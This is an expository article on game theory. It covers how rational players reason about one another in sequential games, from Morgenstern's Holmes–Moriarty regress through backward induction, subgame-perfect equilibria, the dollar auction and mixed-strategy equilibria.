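# Rational-play assumptions in sequential games: how one player's reasoning depends on what the others are expected to do

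## When each player's best choice depends on the others' best choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make choices and the result for each of them depends on what all of them do. Game theorists call such a situation a game and its participants players, which may be people, firms, armies or governments. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its first general form in 1944. Much of game theory assumes rational play, meaning that each player chooses whatever best serves their own aims, given what they expect of the others, and expects the others to choose in the same way.

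In a sequential game, the players move one after another. The first player has to predict what the others will do later, perhaps in situations that never arise. The others' later choices depend in turn on what they expect the first player to do. Each player's rational choice therefore depends on what is rational for the others.

### The weather and the pursuer

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because her decision doesn't affect whether it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls such choices parametric and gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second lies under a cliff and has a 10% chance that a falling rock will crush him, and the third is full of cobras and has a 20% chance of a bite. The traveller can watch the rocks and snakes for a while, estimate the odds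 and rank the bridges. If the safe bridge is a day's hard walk away, he also has to weigh the walk against the 10% risk, but he can still calculate which bridge is best.

Now suppose a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank. She will shoot the traveller if she is waiting at the bridge he picks, and otherwise he escapes. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so she will expect him there, and he had better risk the rocks. But she can work that out too, which seems to leave the cobras, and she can predict that choice as well. The pursuer has the same problem, because the traveller can also find any good reason she has for waiting at a particular bridge and use it to avoid her.

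Not everyone accepts that this is a different kind of decision. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), says that other people's acts, like natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world", to which a rational person attaches probabilities. Rosenthal (1981) argued similarly in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. He asked people to compare a sure sum with a gamble on a stranger, who could either give them a million dollars and collect one dollar himself, or leave both of them with nothing. Even when Rosenthal described the stranger as very sensible, people invariably considered some sure sum below a million just as good as the gamble. He concluded that a player should treat the other's move as a risk, exactly as if chance were going to make it.

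Stalnaker and Rosenthal seem right that once the traveller has a probability for each bridge, he can do the same arithmetic as he did with the rocks. But that probability is harder to get with a pursuer. Counting rocks doesn't change how often they fall, whereas to assign a probability to the pursuer's position, he has to guess how she reasons, and her reasoning starts from a probability for his position.

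### Holmes, Moriarty and the endless chain

Morgenstern came to this problem from economic forecasting. During a stay at Harvard he wrote a critical study of the forecasters' methods, which he published in Austria in 1928 as *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"). According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for the regular patterns that the Harvard Economic Service claimed to find in its curves. He also objected in principle that if people believe a forecast, they act on it, and their actions make it false. He illustrated this with the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories.

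Morgenstern returned to Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes in a 1935 article, "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium", to attack economists who assumed that everyone in a market foresees the future correctly. Glasner (2017) reproduces the passage in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*. Holmes has seen Moriarty at the station in London and leaves on the train for Dover. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster special train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off at a station on the way, and he is right. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to the intermediate station. Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and Moriarty would then have changed his plan again. Morgenstern thought the problem gets worse with more than two people, as in any market.

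Morgenstern wrote that the chain of guesses "can never be broken by an act of knowledge". Only an arbitrary decision to do one thing can break it, and even then the break doesn't last, because the other person would have to foresee that decision too. He inferred that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible. He also saw no easy way to assume limited foresight instead, since a theorist would have to state the limits exactly, and limits tight enough to solve the problem would deprive the theory of the full rationality it was meant to have.

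Morgenstern suggests that the man with the weaker mind might have surrendered at Victoria Station, since the flight had become pointless. This seems hard to reconcile with the rest of the passage. Surrender makes sense if each man can think only a limited number of steps ahead and both know who can think further. But if the chain of reasoning has no end, neither man ever gets ahead of the other, and neither has a reason to give up.

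In 1938 the Nazis dismissed Morgenstern from his posts in Vienna, and he moved to Princeton, where he began to work with von Neumann. Their 1944 book, *The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, retells the Holmes story, and Morgenstern regarded it as an outgrowth of the 1928 book. By then the story had a numerical solution, which Carter (1988) sets out in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Each man picks his station at random, with odds that von Neumann and Morgenstern could calculate.

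### A regress and a circular definition

Morgenstern's chain combines two distinct difficulties. One is a problem of procedure, the endless regress of "I think that you think that I think," and so on. Each thought is a response to the one before it, and a person who starts with no opinion about what the other will do never reaches a settled one.

The definition of a rational choice can also be circular. Suppose "the rational choice for Ann" means the choice that is best for her given Bob's rational choice, and "the rational choice for Bob" means the choice that is best for him given Ann's. These definitions seem defective regardless of what Ann and Bob are thinking, because each phrase gets its meaning from the other, and it is unclear whether either has any meaning.

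School algebra shows that the two can come apart. Take the equations

x = 6 − 2y and y = 6 − 2x.

The equations x = 6 − 2y and y = 6 − 2x define x and y in terms of each other, but the definition is sound because they have exactly one solution, x = 2 and y = 2. Repeated substitution won't reach that solution from a wrong first guess, however. Starting with x = 1 gives y = 4, which gives x = −2, which gives y = 10, and the numbers move further apart with every round. With the equations x = y and y = x, any guess comes back unchanged after one round, but every number is a solution, so the equations don't determine which one is meant.

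When each player's best choice is defined in terms of the other's, the definition can have more than one solution or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on epistemic foundations describes a coordination game in which Ann picks up or down while Bob picks left or right. Both get 1 if the result is up and left, or down and right, and otherwise both get nothing. If Ann expects left she plays up, and if Bob expects up he plays left, so their reasoning quickly reaches a consistent pair of choices. Down and right is equally consistent, so the definition has two solutions and no way to choose between them. In the Holmes story, Moriarty wants to be at Holmes's station and Holmes wants to be at the other one. If each man must settle on one station, no pair of choices suits both, so the definition has no solution and the regress keeps repeating the same four combinations. The regress and the lack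 of a solution occur together in the story, which is probably why they look like a single difficulty.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave half of an answer to Morgenstern in a 1937 paper, "Economics and Knowledge". Glasner reads Hayek as saying that equilibrium is a state in which people's expectations are correct and their plans fit together. Correct foresight is therefore part of what "equilibrium" means, and Morgenstern had mistaken it for a cause. If a particular game has no equilibrium, nobody in it can have correct foresight, but that is a problem with the game rather than with the idea of foresight in general.

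This definition of matching expectations answers the charge of circularity, but it does not resolve the regress because it does not explain how two people would come to have such expectations.

### A game with four moves

In a small example, Ann and Bob take turns, with Ann moving first and third and Bob second and fourth. On each turn, a player can take, which ends the game, or pass, which gives the other player the turn. The game also ends if Bob passes at the fourth move.

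| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann takes at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody takes | 4 | 3 |

The two players' combined payoff grows with every pass, from 1 to 2, 4, 6 and finally 7. But a player who passes gets one unit less than by taking if the other player takes on the next move. Rosenthal introduced a game with this structure in 1981, and the many games based on it are called centipede games.

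A *game tree* is a diagram of every course a game can take. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes such a game by its players, the complete sequences of moves, a rule for who moves at each point, and the players' preferences. The tree of the four-move game has four decision points in a row and five endings.

A *payoff* is a number that represents how much a player wants an ending. It already includes everything the player cares about, such as any concern Ann has for Bob's welfare. The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Ann's payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 mean that she is indifferent between Bob taking at move 4 and a fair coin toss that decides whether she takes at move 1 or at move 3.

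In a game of *perfect information*, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The four-move game is an example, since Bob knows at his first turn that Ann has passed. Holmes and Moriarty lack perfect information because each must choose a station without seeing the other's choice. The four-move game also has *complete information*, a different property, which means that everyone knows the tree and the payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on.

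A *subgame* is the part of a game from some decision point onward, treated as a game itself. After two passes, for instance, the subgame starts with Ann, who can take, giving payoffs of (3, 1) with hers listed first, or pass and let Bob choose between (2, 4) and (4, 3).

A *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies what a player does at every point where that player might have to move. Ann has four strategies, since she can plan to take or pass at move 1 and to take or pass at move 3. One of them is "take at move 1, pass at move 3", even though taking at move 1 means that move 3 never comes. The theory needs the second half of this plan because Bob's decision at move 2 depends on what Ann would do at move 3, and so does whether Ann was wise to take at move 1. *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) points out that the sequential description of a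 game lets a theorist study players who consider their plans whenever they have to decide, as well as at the start. Bob also has four strategies, which makes sixteen pairs of strategies for only five endings, so many different pairs lead to the same result.

A *belief* is a set of probabilities, one for each strategy the other player might be using. Ann might think there is a one-in-four chance that Bob will take at move 2 and a three-in-four chance that he will pass at move 2 and take at move 4. She may also have higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what Bob believes.

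A *rational* choice maximises the player's expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by the probabilities the player assigns to them. Ann gets 1 for certain if she takes at once. With the belief just described, she can expect ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 3 = 2.25 if she passes and plans to take at move 3, and ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5 if she plans to pass both times. Passing and then taking is therefore the rational plan. It is rational even if Bob takes at move 2 and Ann gets nothing, because rationality in this sense does not require true beliefs.

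A *best reply* to a belief is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given that belief. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob will take at move 4 if he gets there, and she gives probability p to his passing at move 2. Passing and then taking has an expected payoff of 3p for her, and taking at once pays 1, so her best reply is to pass first if p is above one third and to take at once if it is below. The right value of p depends on what Bob expects Ann to do at move 3, so the reasoning is again circular.

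A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some alternative is better whatever the others do, and *weakly dominated* if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Bob's plan to pass at both his turns is weakly dominated by his plan to pass at move 2 and take at move 4. The two plans give him the same payoff if Ann takes at either of her turns, but if she passes twice, taking gives him 4 and passing gives him 3. No strategy in the four-move game is strictly dominated.

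*Common belief in rationality* means that everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Before the first move of the four-move game, it includes Bob's belief that Ann is rational, Ann's belief that Bob believes this, and every longer chain of such beliefs.

### Ways out of the circle

Sometimes a player's best choice doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on game theory reads Plato's account of the battle of Delium as an example. A soldier reasons that if the defence is going to hold, it will probably hold without him, and if it is going to break, staying is even more dangerous. Running is better for him either way, so he doesn't need to predict what his comrades will do. If they all reason this way, the army flees, although every man in it would have preferred to stand and win. In a sequential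 game with a last move, the player who makes that move doesn't need to predict anyone either. Bob at move 4 only has to compare 4 with 3, and the players before him can then reason from what he will do.

When there is no such starting point, a theorist can accept that the reasoning is circular and look for expectations that would prove correct if everyone held them. Expecting up and left in the coordination game is an example. This approach treats the interdependent definitions of the players' best choices as a pair of equations, which may have several solutions or none.

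A more cautious method is to eliminate strategies that a rational player would not choose, which are those that are not a best reply to any belief about what the other players will do. Eliminating them may rule out the only beliefs that justified some of the remaining strategies, so those are eliminated too, and the process repeats until no more can be removed. The players do not have to predict one another's choices correctly, but each may be left with several strategies.

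Finally, real people may stop reasoning about each other's choices after a few steps. In Conan Doyle's *Memoirs of Sherlock Holmes*, the chase ends with Moriarty stopping one step too soon. Holmes watches Moriarty's train rush past and remarks that it would have been a master stroke had his enemy "deduced what I would deduce and acted accordingly".

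## Backward induction and the games in which it works

The player who makes the last move in a game has no later choices to predict, so the player before has to predict only that last choice. The player before that has to predict two choices, and so on back to the start. Each prediction depends only on predictions about later moves, so the reasoning is never circular. Game theorists call this method backward induction.

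### Solving the four-move game

Backward induction gives every position in a game a value, which consists of one payoff for each player. V(h) is the value of position h, and ha is the position that follows if the player at h chooses action a.

- If h is an ending, V(h) is the list of payoffs at that ending.
- If player i moves at h, then V(h) = V(ha), where a is the action that gives player i the most in V(ha).

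In the four-move game, Bob at move 4 gets 4 by taking and 3 by passing. He takes, so the value of move 4 is (2, 4). At move 3 Ann gets 3 by taking and 2 by passing, because Bob would then take. She takes, so the value is (3, 1). At move 2 Bob compares 2 with 1 and takes, for a value of (0, 2). At move 1 Ann compares 1 with 0 and takes, so the game ends immediately with payoffs of (1, 0), although both players would have done better with any of the last three endings.

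Van Benthem and Gheerbrant (2010) point out in *Game Solution, Epistemic Dynamics and Fixed-Point Logics* that the numbers change meaning during backward induction. Ann's 3 for taking at move 3 is what she would receive. The 0 she expects from passing at move 1 depends on a forecast of Bob's behaviour, and theorists disagree about whether common belief in rationality supports that forecast.

The solution gives each player a complete plan, which is to take at every turn. It is an example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, an idea that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A Nash equilibrium consists of one strategy for each player, each a best reply to the rest. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that wouldn't occur if the players followed those strategies. Suppose Bob plans to take at both his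 turns, and Ann plans to take at move 1 but to pass at move 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching, but it isn't subgame-perfect, because at move 3 Ann would get 3 by taking and only 2 by passing. For finite games, *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) proves that backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

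### Checking one move at a time

According to the *one-deviation property*, a set of strategies is subgame-perfect if no player, at any position, could gain by changing the action at that position alone and then returning to the plan. This removes the need to compare each player's plan with every alternative plan at every position. The four-move game requires only four comparisons: 4 against 3, 3 against 2, 2 against 1 and 1 against 0.

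To see why it is enough to check single departures, suppose that Ann could gain by changing her plan at several points. If every play of the game ends, only finitely many of those changes affect the result. At the last of them she departs from her plan just once, which by assumption doesn't help, so she does at least as well by dropping that change. The same argument applies to the change before it, and so on until none are left. The combined change therefore can't have been an improvement.

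The argument can fail if play may go on forever. For example, suppose a lone player receives 0 for stopping on any day and 1 for never stopping. The plan "stop every day" passes every one-move test, because continuing today and stopping tomorrow still gives 0. But never stopping is better. Theorists usually exclude such cases with a condition on the distant future. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) compares several such conditions, including "continuity at infinity", which roughly means that events very late in the game can change the payoffs only very slightly.

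### Every play must end

Backward induction starts from a game's endings, so every path must end, but there need not be a limit on how long the game can last. *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Apt and Simon, 2021) studies *well-founded* games, which may have infinitely many positions but have no infinite path. A well-founded game is finite if every player always has finitely many options, so in an infinite one some player must at some point choose from infinitely many.

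In Apt and Simon's bargaining game, Ann first names a whole number k of 2 or more, claiming all but 1/k of some good. While k is above 2, Bob can either reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, or ask for a better one, which makes Ann lower k by one. When k reaches 2, which is an even split, Bob accepts or rejects. Every play ends, but there is no limit on how long a play can last, because Ann can start with any number, however large.

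The *rank* of a game measures how far it is from its endings. An ending has rank 0, and the rank of any other position is the smallest number larger than the ranks of all positions one move later. For a finite game, this is the length of the longest play, so the four-move game has rank 4. In the bargaining game, the position after Ann chooses k has a finite rank that grows with k without limit. The starting position therefore has rank ω (omega), the first number after all the whole numbers in the extended series called the *ordinals*. After Ann's choice, the rank falls with every move.

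This lets Apt and Simon describe the subgame-perfect equilibria of a game in terms of those of its smaller parts. For each possible first move w, let t(w) be a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game that follows w. These strategies, together with a first move w*, form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game exactly when

the first mover's payoff from t(w*) ≥ the first mover's payoff from t(w), for every w.

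In the bargaining game, Bob accepts an even split because 50 is better than nothing. At k = 3, he asks for a better offer because that leads to the even split, and the same holds for every larger k. Every opening therefore gives Ann exactly 50. The game has infinitely many subgame-perfect equilibria, one for each k, and they all end in an even split.

A computer that evaluated the positions one by one would never get back to Ann's first move, because it would have infinitely many other positions to evaluate before that. Apt and Simon therefore use backward induction as a method of proof rather than as an algorithm.

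Backward induction can also fail in games that have a last move but no first one. *Games with infinite past* (2025) finds that it can produce strategies for these games that nobody could have been following. For example, suppose that a player has been choosing 0 or 1 every day forever, and plans to choose 1 on any day if and only if every earlier choice was 0. The player gets the same payoff whatever happens, so every choice is optimal, but no sequence of choices fits the plan. If the player ever chose 1, all the earlier choices were 0, so the plan required a 1 on the day before as well, but the player chose 0. If the player never chose 1, the plan required a 1 every day.

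### A best choice must exist

In the ultimatum game, Ann claims an amount x out of 100. If Bob accepts, she gets x and he gets the rest, and if he rejects, both get nothing. When Ann may claim any real number from 0 to 100 inclusive, the game has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which she claims 100 and Bob accepts every claim. Bob is indifferent at 100, but he can't reject that claim in equilibrium, because Ann would then have no best claim. She could improve on any claim below 100 by claiming slightly more.

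Apt and Simon remove the two extreme claims, so that x must lie strictly between 0 and 100. Bob now always gets something by accepting, so backward induction implies that he accepts every claim. But Ann could always claim slightly more, so she has no best choice, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium even though it lasts only two moves.

The game still has Nash equilibria. In one, Ann claims 60 and Bob plans to accept 60 or less and reject anything higher. This depends on a threat that Bob would have no reason to carry out. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on such threats, and since all the Nash equilibria of this game do, it has no subgame perfect equilibrium.

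Apt and Simon prove that a well-founded game with finitely many possible outcomes always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If Ann had to make her claim in whole cents, for instance, she would claim 99.99. The lack of an equilibrium seems to come from treating money as infinitely divisible, not from anything about bargaining.

### Ties

A *relevant tie* occurs when a player who has to move would get the same payoff from two endings that can still be reached. Suppose Ann can either take or pass to Bob, who then goes left or right.

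| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann takes | 1 | 0 |
| Ann passes, Bob goes left | 3 | 2 |
| Ann passes, Bob goes right | 0 | 2 |

Ann should pass if Bob would go left and take if he would go right. Both pairs of strategies are subgame-perfect equilibria. If she is unsure what he would do, she should pass if she thinks the chance of left is above one third, but Bob's payoffs don't help her estimate that chance. Bob would like her to expect left, because he gets 2 if she passes and 0 if she takes. But once she has passed, he gets 2 whichever way he goes, so he has no reason to prefer left.

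The answer is now a set of endings. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) gives an exact rule for finding it. For each action, find the mover's worst payoff among the solutions of the game that follows, and let β be the highest of these worst payoffs. An ending belongs to the set if it is a solution of the game that follows some action and gives the mover at least β. Here taking guarantees Ann 1 and passing guarantees her 0, so β = 1. The set therefore contains (1, 0) and (3, 2) but not (0, 2).

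In other areas of mathematics, one can often remove a tie by changing the numbers slightly. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, objects that a player's choice between two equally good endings may matter a great deal to other players, whose reactions may then matter to that player. In the game in the table above, a bonus of 0.001 for going left gives one solution, in which Bob gets slightly more than 2, while the same bonus for going right gives a different solution, in which Ann takes and Bob gets nothing.

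Another approach is to adopt a rule about how players break ties. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant describe a version of backward induction in which each player expects the others to break ties in the way that is worst for that player. Under this rule, Ann takes. If she expected the best, she would pass. In a more cautious version, players reject a move only if every ending it can lead to is worse than every ending of some alternative, which rules out none of the moves in the table. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant conclude that solution methods "are not neutral", since each includes assumptions about what the players are like.

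Megiddo would break ties by looking at how the other player has behaved. In his example, Ann decides whether Bob gets 1 or 0, and Bob then decides whether Ann gets 1 or 0. Neither decision affects the decider's own payoff. If Bob treats Ann as she treated him, Ann does best to give him 1, and both get 1. Megiddo treats Bob's wish to reciprocate as a secondary preference, which operates only when the payoffs are equal. This seems a coherent reply to the objection that Bob's payoffs should already include the wish, which would remove the tie. But it gives up an essential feature of backward induction, that a choice depends only on what can still happen and never on how the players got there.

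Ties can cause trouble even when all the solutions recommend the same move. Seven gives an example with the same order of moves as the four-move game but different payoffs:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann takes at move 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody takes | 3 | 3 |

Bob is indifferent at move 4. If he would pass there, everyone passes throughout, and Ann gets 3. If he would take there, Ann would take at move 3, so Bob takes at move 2, and Ann again gets 3. Ann passes at move 1 in both solutions. But she gets nothing if both players follow the first solution until move 4 and Bob then takes, as he would in the second. Each of these choices is part of some solution, although the whole sequence isn't part of any. Under one of Seven's rules, Ann guards against such mixtures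 and takes her 2.5 at once. Under another, she assumes everyone will be cautious in the same way later, which makes it safe to pass.

Apt and Simon show that a well-founded game without relevant ties has at most one subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the game also has finitely many outcomes, it has exactly one. The original four-move game meets both conditions.

### Chess

Chess has only three results, so many of its endings have equal payoffs. These ties don't complicate backward induction, because any two endings that are equally good for White are also equally good for Black, so neither player has to guess how the other will choose between them. Apt and Simon prove that in any well-founded game with this feature, all subgame-perfect equilibria give the same payoffs.

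According to a famous theorem about chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Writers usually credit it to a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. According to a history of game theory from UCLA (2017), Zermelo's paper didn't contain a proof, and the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár gave the first one. Schwalbe and Walker, in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, argue that most modern versions of the theorem are only partly related to what Zermelo did. Zermelo also didn't use backward induction. Apt and Simon think it probably first appeared in game theory in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and in 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the general theory of finite game trees.

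Apt and Simon's proof starts from games with only two possible results. In such a game, one side can always force a win, because if the player to move has no move that leads to a forced win, then every move leads to a forced win for the opponent. If every draw in chess is counted as a win for Black, it follows that either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw. If every draw is instead counted as a win for White, either Black can force a win or White can force at least a draw. Together these leave only three possibilities: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

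This assumes that every game of chess ends, which the current rules ensure by automatically declaring a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Seven shows that the rules about repeated positions don't affect who can force a win. For each position P that a player can win, let H(P) be the largest number of moves since the last capture or pawn move at which P is still winning. The player can always choose a move that would win even at that count. If that move isn't a capture or a pawn move, the count rises by one and the new position is still winning, so its H must be larger than the old one. A repeated position would need an H larger than its own, so a player who can force a win can do so without repeating any position.

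### Simultaneous moves

Backward induction also requires perfect information. Suppose Ann can take 2 at the start, or pass and play a final round in which she chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right, neither seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 for up and left, 1 for down and right, and 0 otherwise. Neither player moves last in the final round, so each player's best choice depends on the other's, as it did for Holmes and Moriarty. If they would both expect up and left, the round is worth 3 to Ann and she should pass, but if they would both expect down and right, it is worth 1 and she should take the 2. Backward induction gives no way to choose between these cases, so it doesn't determine her first move.

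Backward induction can still work on whole stages of a game. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* divides a game into stages, each of which runs from the start of one subgame to the starts of the next. A set of strategies is subgame-perfect if and only if no player can gain by changing plans within a single stage. Within a stage, however, the players' choices may depend on one another, so the theorist needs another way to solve it.

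When a player has to move without knowing what has already happened, no new subgame starts at that point. The usual extension for these games is *sequential equilibrium*, which adds the player's beliefs about the earlier moves and requires each choice to be best given those beliefs. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) calls it the mildest generalisation of subgame perfection, but prefers a stricter concept that also rules out weakly dominated plans for the rest of the game.

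### A circular definition that works

Backward induction can also start with every move allowed and remove the bad ones. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant's cautious version does this in rounds, each time removing any move whose remaining endings are all worse for the mover than every remaining ending of some alternative.

In the four-move game, the first round removes only Bob's pass at move 4. Ann's pass at move 3 survives because it might still earn her 4 rather than 3. Once Bob's pass is gone, Ann's pass can earn her only 2, so the second round removes it. The third round removes Bob's pass at move 2, and the fourth removes Ann's pass at move 1. A fifth round would change nothing, so the remaining set of moves is a *fixed point* of the procedure, an input that the procedure returns unchanged.

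This gives a definition of backward induction that doesn't mention any order of calculation. On a finite game tree, it is the largest set S of moves with two properties:

- S contains at least one move at every position where someone has to move.
- If S contains a move from x to y, and z is any alternative to y, then some ending that S allows after y is at least as good for the player at x as some ending that S allows after z.

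The definition is sound even though S appears in its own conditions. Removing moves can only reduce the endings that are still possible, so a move that should be removed in one round should still be removed later. The rounds therefore always reduce the set of moves to the same largest set that meets the conditions. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant show that one can write this definition in *first-order fixed-point logic*, which extends ordinary logic with a way to define things as fixed points. The same formula describes both the solution and the steps for computing it.

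### Infinite trees and the dollar auction

A largest fixed point can also make sense when there are no last moves to start from. Computer scientists use *coinduction* to reason about infinite objects, such as programs that never stop. *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (Lescanne, 2011) applies it to infinite game trees. Lescanne defines subgame-perfect equilibria as the largest collection of strategy combinations in which each combination meets three conditions: following the strategies from any position eventually leads to an ending, the current mover can't gain by choosing differently, and the strategies after each possible move also belong to the collection.

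To prove that a combination belongs, one assumes that its continuation does and then checks the current move. This isn't circular, because the proof has to check at least one move before it uses the assumption and so reaches each position after finitely many steps.

In Lescanne's simplest example, Ann and Bob take turns choosing to stop or continue, and whoever stops gets 0 while the other gets 1. Suppose Ann always continues and Bob always stops. Ann gets 1 by continuing and would get 0 by stopping. Bob gets 0 whether he stops now or continues once and stops at his next turn. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The reverse, in which Bob always continues and Ann always stops, is also one.

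We can't solve such a game by cutting it off after many moves and solving the finite version. The finite solution depends on who has the last turn, however late the cut is, and the infinite game has no last turn. Suppose the cut comes after one of Ann's turns, and she gets 1 if she continues there. Backward induction then has her continuing every time, while Bob is indifferent. If the cut comes after one of Bob's turns, their roles are reversed. Combining the two solutions has both players continuing forever, which isn't an equilibrium because the game never reaches an ending.

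The *dollar auction*, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, is a more realistic game of this kind. Ann and Bob take turns raising their bids by one dollar for a prize worth v dollars, and the loser also has to pay their own bid. Suppose it is Ann's turn and each has bid n dollars. If she stops, she gets −n and Bob gets v − n. If she bids and Bob then stops, she gets v − n − 1 and Bob gets −n.

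Again there are two simple equilibria, in which one player always bids and the other always stops. If Bob always bids, Ann should stop, because another bid would only increase her loss from n to n + 1. If Ann always stops, Bob should keep bidding, because he will win for one more dollar. The same reasoning holds with the players swapped. When v is more than 1, "both always stop" is not a Nash equilibrium, because if Bob is always going to stop, Ann can bid a dollar and win v − 1. Lescanne says that earlier authors had put a limit on the bids, concluded that both players should give up at once, and extended this to the unlimited auction. He had believed that "both always stop" was an equilibrium, and changed his mind when he couldn't prove it with Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

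Truncating an infinite game isn't always misleading. Lescanne also studied an endless version of the centipede game, in which the payoffs keep growing. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium he found was for both players to stop at every turn, as in the finite versions.

Abramsky and Winschel (2012), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, extend Lescanne's approach. They describe all the subgame-perfect equilibria of the dollar auction and prove a form of the one-deviation property without assuming that later payoffs count for less. In their framework, as in Lescanne's, a play that never ends has no payoff, so the problem of the person who does best by never stopping doesn't arise.

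Lescanne claims that escalation, in which both players keep bidding far beyond the value of the prize, can be rational. At each of her turns, Ann can follow the equilibrium in which Bob is about to give up, and Bob can reason the same way about Ann at each of his. Both then bid forever, and every bid is the right move in some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

This proves less than it may seem to, because the two players are following different equilibria. Their joint behaviour therefore isn't an equilibrium, and each is wrong about the other at every turn. Whatever Ann has already spent, one more bid costs her a dollar and wins v if Bob stops, so it is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that he will stop is above 1/v, or one in ten for a ten-dollar prize. That belief is reasonable early on but harder to defend after Bob has answered a hundred bids in a row, though the definition of rationality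 doesn't rule it out. The argument also assumes that neither player can run out of money. Lescanne accepts this, and writes that escalation is irrational in a world of finite resources.

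## Equilibrium as a fixed point of expectations

Holmes and Moriarty each choose a station without seeing the other's choice, so there is no last move from which backward induction could start. Each man's expectation depends on the other's, but a theorist can still look for a pair of expectations that would turn out correct if both men held them.

### The best-reply correspondence

Suppose Ann's strategy is p and Bob's is q. Either may be *mixed*, which means that it assigns probabilities to the player's ordinary, or *pure*, strategies. The *best-reply correspondence* B takes a pair of strategies and returns every pair of best replies to them:

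B(p, q) = all pairs (p′, q′) such that p′ is a best reply to q and q′ is a best reply to p.

B is a correspondence rather than a function because it can return more than one pair, as it does whenever a player has several equally good replies. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of B, meaning a pair (p, q) that is among the pairs in B(p, q). If Ann expects Bob to play q and Bob expects Ann to play p, Ann can do no better than p and Bob can do no better than q.

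With pure strategies, the Holmes story has no pair of choices that are best replies to each other. Holmes and Moriarty can each get off at Dover or at Canterbury, the only station on the way, and their best replies keep cycling through the same four combinations.

### Odds for Holmes and Moriarty

In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned numerical payoffs to the story, and Carter reproduces them. The payoffs are Moriarty's, and Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains.

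| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Catching Holmes is worth 100 to Moriarty. His worst result is that Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes to the Continent. If Holmes gets off early and Moriarty rides past, Holmes is alive but still in England, which is worth 0 to Moriarty.

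Let h be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty's expected payoff is 100h if he goes to Dover and −50h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 150h if he stops at Canterbury. If one of these were larger, he would choose that station for certain, Holmes would avoid it, and the cycle would start again. In equilibrium they must be equal, which gives h = 2/5. Now let m be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. Holmes's expected loss is 150m − 50 if he goes to Dover and 100 − 100m if he gets off at Canterbury. These must also be equal, which gives m = 3/5. So Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 3/5, and Moriarty's expected payoff, called the *value* of the game, is 40.

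Even if Moriarty knows that Holmes goes to Dover two times in five, he expects a payoff of 40 from either station, so knowing the odds doesn't help him choose. This answers Morgenstern's objection that each man would foresee any decision that broke the chain of guesses.

Each man's odds have to leave the other indifferent between his options, which can have surprising results. Suppose Moriarty lost 100 instead of 50 if Holmes escaped to the Continent. Dover would then be worth more to Holmes, but he would go there less often, one time in three, because Moriarty would now go there two times in three.

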